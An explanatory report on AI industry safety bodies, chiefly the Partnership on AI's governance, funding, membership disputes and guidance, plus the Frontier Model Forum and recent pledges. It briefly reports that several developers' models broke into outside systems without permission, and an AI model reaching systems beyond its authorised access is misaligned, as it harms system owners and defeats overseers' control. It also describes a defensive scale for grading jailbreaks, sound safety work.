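# Industry bodies for AI safety: the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and their successors

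## What these bodies are and why competitors form them

An industry body for AI safety is an organisation through which competing AI developers coordinate on safety. Companies founded some of these bodies, and governments convened others. The oldest, the Partnership on AI, dates from 2016. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to both the Partnership and the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that they announced with Anthropic in July 2023. None of these bodies is a regulator, and a company can ignore or leave one without breaking any law.

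How much these bodies matter depends partly on what governments do. In the United States, the federal centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Developers and their industry bodies therefore do much of the work of deciding what counts as safe.

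### What an industry body can do

The mildest thing an industry body can do is publish guidance, which members are free to ignore. It can pool information, so that a company that discovers a new attack on its model warns the others before the attack reaches them. It can fund research that no member would pay for alone. It can write standards, which are specific enough for an outsider to check whether a company has met them. For example, a standard would name the tests a model must take before release and the passing score, whereas guidance might only recommend testing. The body can go further and certify, itself or through auditors it has approved, that a company or a model meets the standard. Finally, it can impose sanctions, which are penalties for breaking its rules, such as a fine, publication of the breach or expulsion.

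Guidance can become more formal over time. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers, but it hopes to work out best practice with them that could later inform formal technical standards.

American finance has a body with nearly all of these powers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body that sets and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a government regulator. It can fine brokers or bar them from the trade. Federal law requires most brokers to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority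 for Frontier AI*, reports that they intend to start without government oversight and that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have. The plan also lacks compulsory membership, so the authority so far resembles FINRA mostly in its ambition.

Many of AI developers' promises are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law or contract obliges a company to keep. Seven companies made such commitments at the White House in July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). Six companies signed another set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

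The bodies also differ in whom they admit and who funds them. The Partnership on AI is a multistakeholder body, with members from civil society and academia as well as companies. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists Amazon, Apple and Meta as partners, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, and is funded by donations from foundations and companies. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the category for business associations that serve their members' common interest. Its members pay fees, and their representatives make up its board. US tax law lets a 501(c)(6) lobby far more freely than a charity, though the Forum says it does not lobby.

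Membership of the Forum depends on what counts as a frontier model. The term usually means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Forum counts any general-purpose model that outperforms, on conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company a few months behind the leader can therefore still qualify. The founders' 2023 definition was narrower and covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Lawmakers instead use the amount of computation that went into training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

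| Body | Year | Convener | Members | Money | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Six technology companies | Companies, civil society, academics | Foundations and companies | Publish guidance |
| Technical consortia such as MLCommons | 2020 onwards | Companies and researchers | Mostly companies, some universities | Chiefly member fees | Write standards and benchmarks |
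| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Frontier developers | Member fees | Pool information |
| AI Safety Fund | 2023 | The Forum and foundations | None; it makes grants | Companies and foundations | Fund research |
| US government's AI safety consortium | 2024 | US Commerce Department | Companies, universities, civil society | Federal budget and members' contributions | Publish guidance |
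| Pledges that governments broker | 2023–2026 | US, UK, South Korea, France | Signatories, mainly companies | None of their own | None; each signatory keeps its own promise |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Frontier developers (expected) | Not announced | Write standards, approve auditors; sanctions unknown |

No body in the table has a known power to fine a member.

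### From 2016 to December 2026

Most of these bodies and pledges date from either the year beginning in mid-2023, when chatbots had just become widely used, or the autumn of 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems.

- September 2016: Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- December 2020: MLCommons, a consortium that maintains shared tests for machine learning, opens.
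- July 2023: Seven companies make safety commitments at the White House. Later that month four of them announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- October 2023: The Forum and several philanthropic partners announce the AI Safety Fund.
- February 2024: The US Commerce Department convenes its AI safety consortium.
- May 2024: Around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agree to publish frameworks for measuring and limiting the misuse of their most advanced models, as Mobile World Live reported in *AI leaders commit to safe AI development*.
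- March 2025: The Forum's members agree to warn one another of threats and weaknesses.
- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposes a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before release.
- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027, on the word of unnamed people.
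- 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord.
- 9 November 2026: President Macron of France gathers governments and companies behind the Paris Call for AI safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral sign.
- 10 November 2026: Australia announces that it will legislate binding safety duties for frontier developers.
- 4 December 2026: King Charles launches the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. Executives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attend, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) makes clear.

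### Why developers say they cooperate

Developers of frontier models face many of the same attackers, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the Forum's four founders promised secure channels for telling one another and governments about risks. They modelled these on cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw privately before they publish it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) goes further, arguing that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

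Competitors also form these bodies because testing takes money and time, and a company that does more of it than its rivals may lose customers to one that skipped the tests. A rule that everyone follows removes that disadvantage. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They give up little by agreeing until somebody slows down, and each has reason to wait for the others. Hassabis's own proposal would spread the cost of testing across the industry, which he expected to supply most of the money because large-scale testing needs scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power.

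Companies also need shared terms to compare risks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, and many developers grade jailbreaks on their own scales. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a common scale that the Forum has put out for comment until 21 December 2026. The scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and scores each from zero to three on four counts: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily an attacker can deploy it and how easy it is to discover. The first score limits how much the other three can change the result. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score low, since black-market services already sell that. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, which a security team could act on without having to interpret another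 company's scale.

Developers also point to limited government testing. Some people in the group planning the Standards Authority want it to run tests itself because they think the federal centre lacks the resources, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The budget figures support that view, but critics dispute whether the companies being tested should fill the gap.

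### What critics suspect

Critics suspect that membership improves a company's reputation while requiring little of it. The French safety group CeSIA called the Paris Call toothless (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The Associated Press makes a similar point about the outside evaluators whose work Amodei and Altman promote, saying that the companies can limit what evaluators see and can stop using them.

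Others worry more about the Forum's influence on future law. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Confino in 2023 that lawmakers would have to rely on the companies' knowledge, since outsiders cannot know how a firm built its model or what data went into it. He expected regulators to use the Forum cautiously, and said it was up to them, not the companies, to prevent undue influence. Fagan counts any attempt to influence policy as lobbying, and the Forum's founders offered to contribute their work to government initiatives. The Forum says it does not lobby, but it could still shape the law if legislatures later copied its technical standards.

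In September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would serve. Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter because he competes with these companies. His concern is still plausible, since a testing requirement that a large developer can easily afford may force a small one to drop its product.

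### Telling the two accounts apart

In the developers' account, companies form these bodies because they face problems that none can solve alone, and membership leads them to act more safely than they otherwise would. Critics hold that companies form them to protect their reputations, shape the rules and burden rivals, and would have behaved much the same without them. Both accounts can be partly true of the same body, since a company may join to protect its image and still end up testing more.

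Much of the visible activity, including published guidance, fits either account. So does the timing of the White House Accord. Three of its signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached systems they had no permission to enter, which gave them a reason to repair their reputations and also made the danger clear.

Conduct that goes against a member's commercial interest is better evidence. If a member delays a product or pays for extra tests because a shared rule requires it, while comparable non-members do neither, that supports the cooperation hypothesis. Cautious companies may be more likely to join in the first place, however, so comparing the same company before and after joining is a fairer test. A sanction against a prominent member would also be strong evidence. Some promises are easier to check than others. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to put the non-sensitive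 results of model evaluations, in standard formats, into a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Anyone will be able to count the results published there, but outsiders will find it much harder to check the signatories' promise to strengthen internal oversight.

Another piece of evidence is how members respond when a government proposes to make their promises compulsory. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Australian plan that would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and publish safety frameworks, with significant penalties for failure. Developers have volunteered versions of all three. If they opposed the binding version, that would suggest the voluntary one served to make lawmakers see less need for regulation.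 Support would be harder to interpret, because a large company may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so one would have to check whether the rule exempts those rivals.

The planned Standards Authority shows how hard it can be to separate these motives. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the companies' talks to before Amodei's public call, so the plan was more than a quick response to that week's news. Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The accounts rest on unnamed sources, but if this is right, it fits better with the companies wanting to write the rules the government would then enforce than with their simply wanting to keep the government out.

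## The Partnership on AI: founders, members, money and control

The Partnership on AI began with about a year of conversations among research scientists at competing companies. In 2016 they started to discuss setting up a non-profit together, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*. On 28 September that year, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary DeepMind announced the partnership at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York.

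The companies asked the new body to advance public understanding of AI and to formulate best practices for the field, according to TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). Neither task involved checking the members' own conduct. The founders promised to publish research under an open licence and said that, for the moment, they would not use the Partnership to lobby governments. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* reported plans for a "fiercely independent" non-profit, to which the companies had pledged an undisclosed sum over several years.

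Senior AI staff represented the companies. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were the first co-chairs. *Partnership on AI* (Conn, 2016) lists Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM among the other leaders.

Apple joined on 27 January 2017 and was named a founding member. Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* reports that the founders had asked Apple to join at the outset and it had refused. The Partnership's announcement, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), says that Apple had collaborated with it since before the launch. Both accounts could be right if Apple helped informally before it was willing to join.

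The founders also posted eight tenets of responsible development on the Partnership's website, as McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016) noted. Members promise to seek AI that benefits and empowers as many people as possible, support open research into its social effects, protect privacy, make AI systems understandable to people, and oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. The tenets are broad and contain no tests or deadlines, and members can disagree about what counts as a violation. According to The Verge's *Partnership on AI PAI welcomes first China Baidu member* (2018), membership required no legally binding promises, only that a company "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the tenets.

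### The board and its chair

The Partnership became a legal entity in 2017. Its bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Each founding company started with one seat, except Google and DeepMind, which shared one and took turns filling it. TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership* lists six directors from outside the companies: Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank.

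Amodei counted towards the non-profit half of the board because OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI later became one of the largest commercial developers. An equal split therefore depends on how the Partnership classifies organisations and whether it reclassifies them when they change.

The board oversees the organisation, approves its strategy and research framework, and votes on applications to join, but it does not decide what a particular project concludes. The Partnership on AI presents this as a safeguard because it keeps company directors from controlling research findings that would hurt their employers' profits. The same rule also stops the non-profit directors from using their half of the board to insist on tougher recommendations.

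Staff produce the policy papers, and the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to them, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). Outsiders therefore had little way to judge how much a company had shaped a given paper.

Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists the Partnership's directors as working an average of one hour a week, all but one of them unpaid. The Partnership had 28 employees that year. Its conflict-of-interest policy requires directors and key staff to disclose a financial interest in any transaction the Partnership is considering. The tax return's description of the policy does not mention the interest a director's employer may have in what the Partnership recommends.

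Until 2026 the chair came from a founding company. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a database entry compiled from US tax records, lists Horvitz of Microsoft as chair in every filing from 2017 to 2023. Jerremy Holland, director of AI research at Apple, followed him. In March 2026 Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, replaced Holland, who became chair emeritus. The Partnership on AI appointed two vice-chairs at the same time: Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist at the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. None of the three new officers works for a frontier developer.

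However, the founding companies have kept seats on the board. In 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three new board members: Helen King of Google DeepMind, Roslyn Docktor of IBM, and Christina Colclough, whose Why Not Lab campaigns for workers' rights in the use of digital technology. Docktor joined as Rossi, who had represented IBM on the board since the Partnership's founding, stepped down.

### Joining, paying and staying

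Organisations can apply to become partners at any time of year, and the board must approve each application. Companies that join make an annual contribution, which the Partnership on AI classes as a charitable donation and for which it provides no service in return. In its published account of its governance, the Partnership does not state the amount or mention any charge for non-profit partners.

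Partners have to do little to keep their membership. The published rules require companies to make an annual contribution, but they do not require partners to adopt the Partnership's guidance or allow audits of their conduct. They also describe no procedure for expelling a partner. The bylaws may allow the board to remove one, but the Partnership does not state what conduct would lead to removal, so fear of expulsion can hardly influence how companies behave.

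### Where the money comes from

The Partnership raised $59.6 million between 2017 and 2024. ProPublica's yearly figures, in millions of dollars, show how it used the founders' early money.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
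| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

In its first two years, the Partnership took in far more money than its small staff could spend. It then ran a deficit for five years, using up $7.3 million, more than half of its savings. Revenue recovered in 2024, when salaries made up nearly two thirds of spending.

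Contributions made up 93% of revenue in 2024. Most of the rest was $523,000 in rent from tenants. The Partnership paid $638,000 for its own office that year, including utilities and cleaning. The Partnership says companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025 and philanthropic donors 47%.

The 2024 tax return also indicates how much the Partnership depends on a few large donors. To remain a public charity, an organisation like the Partnership normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. The calculation counts each donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, about $700,000 for the Partnership, unless the donor is a government body or itself a publicly supported charity. Between 2020 and 2024 the Partnership received $33.3 million in contributions, of which $15.0 million was above this limit. Donors who each gave more than $700,000 therefore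 provided more than 45% of the contributions, since the $15.0 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. The Partnership still passed the test, with 52% of its support counting as public. The calculation does not show whether the large donors were companies or foundations.

The Partnership on AI says that its main corporate funding always goes to general operations, so that no company can gain undue influence over a particular programme. This makes it harder for a company to pay for a favourable report. But companies can still decline to renew their funding, and the Partnership gets more than half its revenue from them, so it needs to keep most of them satisfied. Its net assets at the end of 2024 equalled about ten months of spending. It could probably absorb the loss of one large donor for a while, but it would have to make cuts if several left together.

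### Members in 2026

By October 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profits. In 2025 it counted more than 140 organisations in 17 countries. New members that year included the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates the risks of AI models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Five more organisations joined in 2026, including the law firm DLA Piper and MLCommons, itself an industry body. The Partnership gave no new total when it announced them.

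In December 2025 the Partnership created a European Steering Committee, its first regional body. Of the 140 partners at the time, 25 had their headquarters in the European Union or the United Kingdom. The committee's 18 members include employees of Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Chatham House and the Future of Life Institute. They advise on strategy, programmes and partnerships but cannot bind the other partners. One of their subjects is how companies apply the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

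In the Partnership on AI's announcement, Peter Van Dyck, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, gave an unusually frank reason for belonging. He said the firm gains "a seat at the table where global AI norms are shaped", which helps it advise clients on compliance. The firm can get this from attending the meetings. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute wants something different from the same committee. He compared AI to aviation and medicine and hoped the Partnership could help put safeguards in place, which depends on developers changing what they do.

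Most large American developers belong to the Partnership on AI, but its 2025 list of partners does not include Anthropic, xAI or any Chinese developer. Anthropic's absence is notable because Amodei, now its chief executive, sat on the Partnership's first board. Tax records list him as a director only for 2017, when he still worked for OpenAI. Anthropic does coordinate with its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum. Even if every partner fully followed the Partnership's guidance, that guidance would not cover some of the companies whose models matter most for safety.

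### Baidu leaves

The search company Baidu joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member and left in June 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, quoting Wired, gives Baidu's reasons as the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. Baidu said at the time that it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewal, but it was not among the partners in 2025.

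Cost is unlikely to fully explain Baidu's exit. The Partnership's donors gave it a total of $7.3 million in 2020, so Baidu's contribution must have been small for a company of its size. Wired described the exit in the context of worsening relations between the United States and China, which were making it harder for companies in the two countries to work together. It is plausible that these tensions contributed, though the only reasons Wired attributed to Baidu were financial.

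Whichever reason mattered more, Baidu's exit showed a limit of the Partnership's design. Baidu gave up contacts and some reputational benefit by leaving, but it didn't lose access to a market or face a penalty. It had also been the only Chinese member, so its exit left the Partnership with none, as *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* noted. Concordia AI has since restored a Chinese presence, but it advises AI companies and does not compete with them.

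### Access Now resigns

Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights online, resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there. It had joined hoping to change corporate behaviour, but had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically.

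The letter also described a disagreement over policy. Access Now wanted outright bans on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition used for mass surveillance. It complained that members' views differed so radically that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it, and concluded that these publications could never match its position.

The Partnership had produced an educational resource on facial recognition that year without saying whether anyone should use the technology. Terah Lyons, its executive director, told VentureBeat that it decided case by case where it could have the most effect and would not always be best placed to take a stance. It had taken a stance on other subjects, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Two of its founders, Amazon and Microsoft, had a direct commercial interest in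 facial recognition because they were among its best-known vendors. This does not prove that either company blocked a position, since a body that seeks consensus among vendors and campaigners would probably have ended up neutral without pressure from either company.

Lyons also answered the broader charge that companies had not changed. She said that the Partnership had run programmes for only two years, that industry practice changes slowly, and that some corporate members had already made incremental changes. Her main public example was that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake-detection competition overseen by the Partnership. Taking part in a research competition is a modest commitment, because it does not require a company to alter or withdraw a product. Lyons said that work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies' internal practices, but she declined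 to name the companies, so outsiders could not check her claim.

Members did make one costly change that year, when Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June, during mass protests against racial injustice. Lyons did not cite this as a result of the Partnership's work, and the protests are a more obvious cause.

VentureBeat also asked about the power of large technology companies. A US House committee had just concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and that large technology companies had used AI to strengthen their position. All four were founding members of the Partnership. Lyons said the Partnership had produced no research on AI's part in concentrating that power and had formed no committee to study it. It did have a project on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely, a related subject that is less awkward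 for its funders.

Unlike Access Now, the ACLU was still a partner in 2025, and it had fought for facial recognition bans while a member. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but were not on the 2025 list. That may reflect the same frustration, but organisations also let memberships lapse for lack of staff or money, so only Access Now's departure is clear evidence of dissatisfaction with the Partnership itself.

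## What the Partnership on AI has produced, and who followed it

Lyons would not name the companies that had changed their practices by 2020, but the Partnership has since named some users of its work. Its tenth-anniversary page, *Progress Through Partnership*, makes these claims among others.

| Publication | Who used it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations on data enrichment work | Google DeepMind | Adopted them in 2022 |
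| ABOUT ML, on documenting machine-learning systems | The UN humanitarian office OCHA, Intuit, Biologit | Ran pilots in 2022 |
| Synthetic media framework | 16 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok | Reported on their adoption in 2024 |
| Publication norms for AI research | Meta | Cited them when it released a language model in 2022 |
| ABOUT ML | The White House, in its AI Bill of Rights | Cited it in 2022 |
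| Policy papers | Five US agencies, including the Department of Labor | Cited them in 2024 |

DeepMind's decision is the clearest change in practice here. Data enrichment means labelling training data and checking a model's answers, work that developers often contract out. The Partnership's recommendations concern the treatment of the people who do it. The anniversary page gives no details of what DeepMind changed in its contracts or pay. Citations are much weaker evidence of a change in practice, because Meta might well have released its model in the same way without the Partnership's norms.

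### Risk scores in American courts

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk-assessment tools, statistical models that score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The law prompted the Partnership on AI to publish its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* in April 2019. Staff wrote the report with suggestions or text from around 30 to 40 member organisations, and it does not represent the official view of any of them.

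The report sets out ten requirements, which mostly concern courts and legislatures, although the makers of the tools would have to do much of the work. The first is that training data must measure what courts want to know, which is whether a defendant will commit a crime. The available records mostly show whom the police arrested, and police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than white Americans, who use the drug at similar rates. A model trained on arrests would therefore treat differences in policing as differences in how dangerous people are. Other requirements are that each score come with an estimate of its uncertainty, that researchers be able to inspect the tool's design and data, and that courts publish independent audits. The Partnership believed that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points.

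Within days of the report's publication, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had helped introduce pretrial risk assessment, endorsed the report's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), while still recommending assessments that researchers had validated. Evidence that the report affected courts is harder to find. The Partnership's anniversary page omits the 2019 report. California's law was already on hold until a referendum in 2020, so the law's fate would be weak evidence of the report's influence.

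### Did the report serve its corporate members?

The best-known attack on this work came from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which belonged to the Partnership. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Ochigame argued that technology companies accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. In Ochigame's view, talk of "ethical AI" helps these companies by shifting the question from whether to use a technology to how to fix it.

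Ochigame's main example was a statement on the bail law that the Partnership's staff were preparing for California's Judicial Council. In November 2018 the staff asked academic members to contribute. Ochigame and three colleagues objected because their research had led them to oppose the tools outright. One colleague wrote in an internal email that the draft validated the tools by presenting bias as a problem that better data could solve. Another thought that MIT and the ACLU made the Partnership look legitimate but had no power in it.

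Joichi Ito, the lab's director, privately shared some of this frustration. When a hedge-fund executive suggested a self-regulatory body for search and social media companies, modelled on FINRA, Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups, and that in the Partnership "they water down stuff we try to say" against pretrial risk scores. Ochigame urged him to leave the Partnership, but the lab stayed.

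According to Ochigame, staff responded to the criticism by adding a sentence to the final statement, saying that many experts thought nobody could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this concession meek and said it was easy to make because none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial risk tools.

The April 2019 report is more critical of the tools than the draft Ochigame described. Nearly all the experts whom the Partnership on AI consulted agreed that the tools were not ready to help detain people without an individual hearing. The report also advises legislatures to compare the tools with other reforms wherever they can, and not just with cash bail. This is a demanding comparison because courts could reduce detention without using an algorithm. The report also asks whether a state may jail someone because of how other people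 with similar characteristics behaved. Better data cannot answer that question, so the charge that the Partnership treated bias as a purely technical problem does not hold for the published text.

Ochigame's criticism of where the report stops is better supported. The report says courts could either stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until their makers had fixed the problems, or try to improve the tools. It calls its ten requirements "minimum requirements for the responsible deployment" of the tools. That phrase assumes that responsible deployment is possible, although members did not agree on whether any tool could ever be good enough to justify detention without a hearing. The report therefore presented the position of the tools' opponents as one of two options. The Partnership went further in 2020, when it argued that PATTERN, the risk-assessment tool for federal prisons,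 should not be used.

The report's text does not show whether the commercial part of the argument is right. Member companies lost nothing by criticising a product they did not sell. Facial recognition was a better test because several of them sold it. The Partnership stayed neutral on facial recognition, which is consistent with Ochigame's explanation but does not prove it.

### Labels for synthetic media

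By contrast, the Partnership's 2023 framework, Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media, concerns products that its members do sell. It came out with ten founding supporters and covers audio, images and video that AI has generated or altered. In it, the Partnership asks companies that build tools for making such media, and those that create or distribute it, to disclose what is synthetic. They can do so directly, such as with a label that viewers see, or indirectly, such as with a signal in the file that software can read. The Partnership also says that conversations among its members in 2019 inspired C2PA, a coalition that writes a technical standard for tracing where content came from.

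Supporters write case reports on how they have applied the framework, which is more than the Partnership asks of its ordinary members. The Partnership based its 2025 analysis on cases from 18 supporters. The last round of cases came from Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa.

The reports vary in how much they show about the framework's influence. The title of one, Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, credits Google's own research. Meedan, which makes a tool for checking content shared on messaging apps, worked with three regional organisations to study harmful content about gender in South Asia. They found that some of it had synthetic components. Meedan concluded that social media platforms should give researchers more data and work more closely with local groups. The finding is useful evidence of a problem,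 but the conclusion is a recommendation to other companies and not a change that the framework brought about.

Even so, the case reports are the best evidence that a broad group of companies has engaged with the Partnership's guidance. They commit a company to a public account of its practice, which critics can later compare with its products. But the companies supply these accounts themselves and have little reason to volunteer their failures. A company that labels AI-generated video may also be responding to lawmakers or its users.

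### How the deployment guidance works

In October 2023 the Partnership addressed how developers release foundation models, the large general models on which other products are built. The Partnership says *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* came out of collaboration among companies, civil society and academics. On a website, a developer chooses one of three model types (specialised, advanced or frontier) and one of four release types. Open release lets outsiders download the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Restricted release offers the model only through the company's own service, closed development keeps it almost entirely inside the company, and research release is for demonstrations. The website then shows which of the 22 possible guidelines in *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) apply.

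The Partnership's website shows ten guidelines for a company that wants to publish the weights of a specialised model, such as one that generates music (the Partnership's own example). Most of the guidelines separate baseline practices, the suggested minimum, from recommended practices that go further.

During development, the company should look for new kinds of risk, test for security weaknesses and set up a process for deciding when not to release a model. Before release, it should test for bias and harmful output, and publish the results along with a list of "key ingredients", such as the computing power and type of training data it used. It should also build in safety features that users cannot easily remove, where this makes sense for the model. A licence that prohibits harmful uses is only a recommended practice.

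In its guidance, the Partnership asks less of the company after release. It recommends monitoring but sets no baseline for it, and for this model monitoring could mean reading comments on the sites where people download it. The Partnership explains in a note that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw systems that others have built with them. Under the guidance, the company should still offer users a way to give feedback. Its contractors should also pay data workers more than a local living wage, which is the most easily checked item on the list.

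The Partnership's guidance advises developers against starting with an open release of a frontier model. Boucher, a blogger who selected a frontier model and an open release, was advised to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access before considering open availability. He called this a slap on the wrist that amounted to "don't do that". Even so, it is one of the few places where the Partnership advises against a commercial choice that some developers have made.

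Whether the advice applies depends on how the developer classifies its own model, and the Partnership does not have to approve that classification. The Partnership defines a frontier model partly as one with much greater capabilities than the current state of the art, and it lists GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples of the less demanding "advanced" type. A company could therefore have released a rival to the best chatbots of 2023 without treating it as frontier. A model also counts as frontier if its provider lets it take actions directly in the real world, which many current AI agents would do.

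The anniversary page names no company that adopted this guidance. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes it, but a listing there shows only that it is available. In November 2024 the Partnership published checklists for three combinations of model and release, and it recommended the approach to EU rule-makers in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*. It later contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That may give some of its ideas more force than publishing them on its website did, although it is unclear which parts of the code, if any, came from the guidance.

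### What developers disclose after release

In 2020 the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about failures of AI systems in use. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, later took over the database, which now holds more than 1,000 reports. Researchers and developers can use it to study past failures, but reporting is voluntary.

The Partnership's own research suggests that AI providers contributed little to third-party incident reporting. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) examined 12 providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found none that systematically reported AI incidents to a third party as of November 2024. Several monitored for incidents and breaches of their usage policies, but few published even a summary of what they found.

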